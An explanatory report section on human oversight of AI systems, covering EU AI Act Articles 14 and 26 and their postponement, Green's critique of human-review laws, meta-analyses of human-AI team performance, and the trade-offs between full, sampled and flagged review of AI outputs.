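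A few studies cover longer periods without assigning anyone to use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. It compares problems that AI can solve more and less easily, and students working with and without supervision. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed a pattern that may reflect reliance on AI improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. Perhaps the elite programmers used AI to add to their practice, while others used it as a replacement. Or people who were already improving slowly may have turned to AI for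 help.

A more convincing study would randomly assign people to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gives hints, or no AI, and follow them for at least a year. It would test everyone without AI at the start, at intervals, and again some weeks after access to the chatbots ended. If the chatbot users fell steadily further behind the group without AI and stayed behind, that would be good evidence of lasting harm. If they caught up after a few days of practice, that would suggest they had mainly been out of practice. The study would also need to measure how many planted errors people catch in a model's work, because someone might become slow at writing code from scratch but remain good at spotting faults in it. The comparison with calculators would hold for that person.

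Such a study would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting an effect of size d takes about 16/d² people per group. For the effect of 0.20 in the better fractions experiment, that is 400 people in each of three groups, or 1,200 in total, before allowing for dropouts.

Keeping one group away from AI would be harder still. In an early trial run of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and a strict warning only reduced this to about 25% in the next trial run. Few people would obey such a rule for a year. Researchers could instead choose at random when each school or hospital department gets a new tool, and compare those that have it with those still waiting. If the four Polish centres had introduced AI at random dates spread over a year or two, it would be much easier to tell a loss of skill from a seasonal effect.

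## Human reviewers: legal duties and measured results

Some laws, such as the American rule on medical translations, require a human reviewer, a person who must check or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. These laws rely on the reviewer to catch the system's errors. The students in the flight simulator and the doctors who received planted errors often failed to do so, so a legal duty to review may protect people less than it appears to.

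### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

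Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the provider's duty as enabling reviewers to be aware of automation bias. A provider could perhaps meet this duty with a warning in the manual, even if reviewers still accepted most of the system's errors. Reviewers who know about the bias might only get better at questioning wrong recommendations, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about it did not reduce their omission errors, in which they missed problems the system had not flagged.

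The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These organisations must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Neither article specifies what share of errors reviewers should catch, or whether "necessary support" includes enough time for each case.

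The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislators can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where they consider this disproportionate. If each person caught 60% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, 16% would get past both. The true share would probably be higher, because two people comparing the same similar faces will often make the same mistake.

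### Which systems it covers, and when

A system can count as high-risk in two ways, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*. The first covers regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, that EU law requires an outside body to assess before they go on sale. The second covers particular uses in eight areas, which INNOQ's *Annex III* lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Examples include deciding who is eligible for public benefits (European Commission, *Essential Services*) and who gets a place at a school or university (European Commission, *Education and vocational training*).

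Most chatbot requests fall outside both groups. Someone at home asking about a headache also has no duties under the Act, because its definition of a deployer, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, excludes personal use. But the same language model could become part of a high-risk system if a university used it to rank applicants.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force a week earlier, postponed it.

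| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses in the eight areas | 2 December 2027 |
| New AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

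Whether a system counts as "older" depends on when the first copy of its type was sold. If a company sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting Article 14. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make errors easier to catch.

The 2026 regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must still support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure any particular level of it. The separate requirement for competent reviewers of high-risk systems remains.

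### Green's case against human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. The weakest ones restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, so having an official approve every recommendation without reading it may be enough to avoid the restriction. Others let officials overrule the system. The most demanding ones call for "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the system and also consider other information, but none of these defines "meaningful" precisely.

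Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies assume. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. The evidence about judges is harder to interpret than a missed gauge in a simulator, because people disagree about how much risk justifies detention, but the racial difference is a clearer sign of poor judgement.

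Green also borrows Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation. Organisations usually adopt a system because it does a task better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green also objects that requiring human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the police disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If only 4 of 100 matches were right, a reviewer who kept all 4 and rejected 90% of the false ones would still pass about 10 false matches. Most of the approved matches would therefore be wrong, and the people who could have prevented this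 were those who chose the system.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* shows how a demand for human judgement can become circular. The court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, but not to let it determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, in which case it needs to be accurate.

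Green would keep people in these decisions but require government agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. Agencies could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved their case.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. Green cites one exception, a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of the research Green reviews also concerns programs that make predictions, such as risk scores, rather than language models. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected if they could not promise human oversight. But the proposed remedy does not depend on either claim being true in every case, because an agency whose reviewers do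 catch errors should be able to show it.

### What a reviewer can add besides catching errors

Supporters of human review can reply that a reviewer also knows things the system does not, gives people someone to appeal to, and can be held responsible. Green accepts part of this, noting that officials constantly meet situations that the rules' writers did not foresee, and that people reasonably want decisions to take account of their circumstances.

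Suppose a system refuses someone a benefit because their bank balance is over the limit, but the money is for a relative's funeral and will be gone in a week. A caseworker who phones the claimant will find this out, while one who sees only the balance will probably confirm the refusal. Doctors who meet a patient have a similar advantage over doctors who read a written case.

An appeal can bring out the same facts, but only if the claimant makes one. Green objects that relying on appeals leaves people to correct the wrong decisions made against them, and many do not know how. If one in five people who were wrongly refused appealed, and nine in ten of those appeals succeeded, 82% of wrong refusals would still stand.

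Holding a reviewer responsible is hard to justify if the reviewer has little power. A caseworker with 200 files a day can sign each one, but cannot fairly be held responsible for errors that would have taken an hour to find. It makes more sense to hold the caseworker responsible for obvious mistakes, and the official who chose the system and set the workload responsible for how many errors get through.

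The reply is therefore a good argument for reviewers who can speak to the people affected and look for new facts, but a much weaker one for reviewers who reread the same data as the system and are mainly useful for catching its errors.

### Does a person with AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a human reviewer does.

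On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. If only accuracy mattered, an organisation that knew which was better would usually have been right to use only that one. To find out, it would have to test both, as the experimenters did.

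When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as in a diagnosis, the combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19 standard deviations. The difference between the two types of task is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on creative tasks could be, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 results.

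Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is because people and AI naturally divide the work when they create something. A person might decide what a picture should show and leave the AI to fill in the details. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI different parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to support a conclusion.

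### Why it helps if the person is better at the task

The results varied most with whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the two together outperformed either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, and its AI was equally accurate in the two shown here.

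| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated. With the birds, both would be right 59% of the time and exactly one of them 36% of the time. To reach 90% together, people must have chosen the right answer in about 86% of the cases where only one was right. If they had always kept their own answer, they would have been right in 61% of those cases.

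With the hotel reviews, either the person or the AI, but not both, would be right 48% of the time. People chose correctly in only about 60% of those cases, whereas always siding with the AI would have been right in 69%. Working alone, people scored 55%, barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding who was right when they disagreed with the AI.

This is a problem for laws that rely on human reviewers, because organisations tend to adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff, and the number of such tasks grows as models improve. An organisation can test its reviewers by having them decide some cases without the AI and comparing their results with the system's. If the reviewers do much worse, they will probably make the system's decisions worse, unless they have information it lacks.

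### Newer experiments with generative AI

Few of the experiments up to 2023 used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the review in *AutoAnalysis*, this time covering only studies of generative AI. AI agents searched for studies, decided which ones qualified and extracted the results. The review included 420 papers by 26 October 2026.

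| Comparison | Up to June 2023, mostly older AI | Up to October 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The pattern is almost the same, although hardly any studies appear in both analyses. The second row for generative AI is less certain than the first, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. Without eight unusual experiments, the shortfall drops from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The gain over people alone may be overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which often means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

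Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This fits the earlier suggestion about dividing the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments that divided tasks may also have differed from the others in other ways. An employer could try having a model extract the figures from an application and a person interview the applicant, instead of having both assess the whole application.

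The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so it probably contains few tests of the best models of late 2026. It also measures performance on tasks researchers chose. The averages cannot show whether a reviewer gives people a fair hearing, or what happens when the reviewer can find facts not on the screen.

### Making reviewers more effective

One way to reduce over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. Green lists this as a promising method, citing 2021 research by Buçinca and colleagues. A reviewer who has already written down "approve" will at least notice the disagreement when the system recommends refusal.

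Tests with language models have been less encouraging. In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors gained no advantage from answering first when the AI was usually right. In Jones and colleagues' study, many students who answered first still gave up correct answers. Deciding first also takes as long as doing the task without AI, which removes much of the reason for having the system. An organisation might reserve this approach for cases where an error would be serious.

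The evidence on AI explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but in the 2026 analysis, people using AI improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. Green cites several studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023 suggests that the results differ because explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make the answer easier to check. For example, "The applicant's income is too high" gives a reviewer little help, while "The payslip for March, page 4, shows 2,900 euros, and the limit is 2,500" lets them check the claim in seconds and perhaps notice that the payslip includes a yearly bonus.

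The effort of correcting an error matters as well as the effort of finding it. In an experiment where 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correcting them took more work. Many review screens probably have this problem, because accepting the output takes one click while rejecting it requires a form.

This finding also raises a doubt about a safeguard at some agencies, which require staff to justify in writing any decision to overrule the system and to get a supervisor's approval for it. Green suggests that researchers evaluate this requirement. It may well prevent careless or prejudiced overrides, such as those by the American judges, but it probably also discourages justified ones. Asking reviewers for a one-sentence explanation of every decision, whether they agree or disagree with the system, would remove the incentive to agree.

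People were better at rejecting wrong answers to reasoning puzzles when they were given both payment and feedback, and doctors did better with accuracy reminders and coloured confidence signals. Feedback may be the hardest of these to provide in an office, because someone has to find out later which decisions were wrong. For example, an employer usually doesn't find out that it rejected a good applicant.

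### Reviewing everything, a sample or only flagged outputs

An organisation also has to decide which outputs to review. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 40 are wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of errors when they spend five minutes on each output, and 30% when they spend one minute. Software can flag the 200 most doubtful outputs, which contain 28 of the 40 errors. For now, assume reviewers never change a correct output.

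| What the reviewer checks | Hours | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 outputs, five minutes each | 83 | 32 | 8 |
| All 1,000 outputs, one minute each | 17 | 12 | 28 |
| A random sample of 200, five minutes each | 17 | 6 | 34 |
| The 200 flagged outputs, five minutes each | 17 | 22 | 18 |
| The flagged outputs and 50 random others, five minutes each | 21 | 23 | 17 |

Carefully reviewing every output corrects the most errors but takes about two working weeks. If the reviewer has only 17 hours, carefully checking just the flagged outputs corrects nearly twice as many errors as glancing at every output. An organisation whose reviewers only glance at each output can still claim that a person reviewed every decision, and Green worries about this false reassurance.

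Reviewers sometimes change correct outputs to incorrect ones, and this affects full review most. If they wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs they check, careful review of all 1,000 outputs adds about 19 new errors and leaves 27 in total. Reviewing only the flagged outputs adds about 3 and leaves 21, in a fifth of the time. With these numbers, full review leaves fewer errors only if reviewers wrongly change less than about 1.2% of the correct outputs they check.

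When reviewers check only flagged outputs, the number of errors they can find depends on the quality of the flags. If the flags were no better than chance, the 200 flagged outputs would contain only 8 errors. Flags based on a model's confidence also miss the errors it makes confidently. In the example, 12 errors are in the 800 outputs that nobody reviews, and the reviewer has no way of knowing this.

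Reviewing a random sample corrects few errors, but it lets the reviewer estimate how many there are. If a reviewer finds 6 errors in a sample of 200, the observed error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 6%. Since the reviewer misses a fifth of errors, the true rate is probably nearer 4%. The reviewer can check the flags in a similar way by adding 50 random outputs to the flagged ones. The reviewer would usually find one error or none in a single batch of 50, but about 6 in ten batches, which is enough to estimate roughly how many errors the flags miss.

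Sampling, like spot checks within a report, works best when errors cluster. Suppose a batch normally contains 5 errors, but a faulty software update raises the number to 200. A reviewer who checks 50 outputs, which takes about four hours, would find an average of 0.2 errors in a normal batch and 8 in the faulty one. The organisation could then hold back the whole batch and check it properly.

*AutoAnalysis* is an example of review by sampling. Its creators checked 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work, and a model from a different company checked another 30. That model found no wrong figures in the results extracted from its 30 papers. This is reassuring, but if one paper in ten contained a wrong figure, a sample of 30 would still include none of them about 4% of the time. The model could also have missed errors, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge.

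Sampling is less suitable for decisions about individuals, because a person wrongly refused a benefit gains nothing from a review of someone else's file. Article 14, as reproduced in European Commission guidance, does not require review of every output, apart from its rule on identifying people, and it allows oversight to vary with the risk. But the EU's data protection law separately restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. A benefits office could have a person examine every refusal and only a sample of the approvals, since a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a wrong approval costs the office money.

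These calculations depend on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which few organisations are likely to know. They could measure it by secretly adding outputs with known errors to reviewers' work and removing them before they take effect. A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 80%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the result is best treated as an upper estimate. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they rely on a reviewer.
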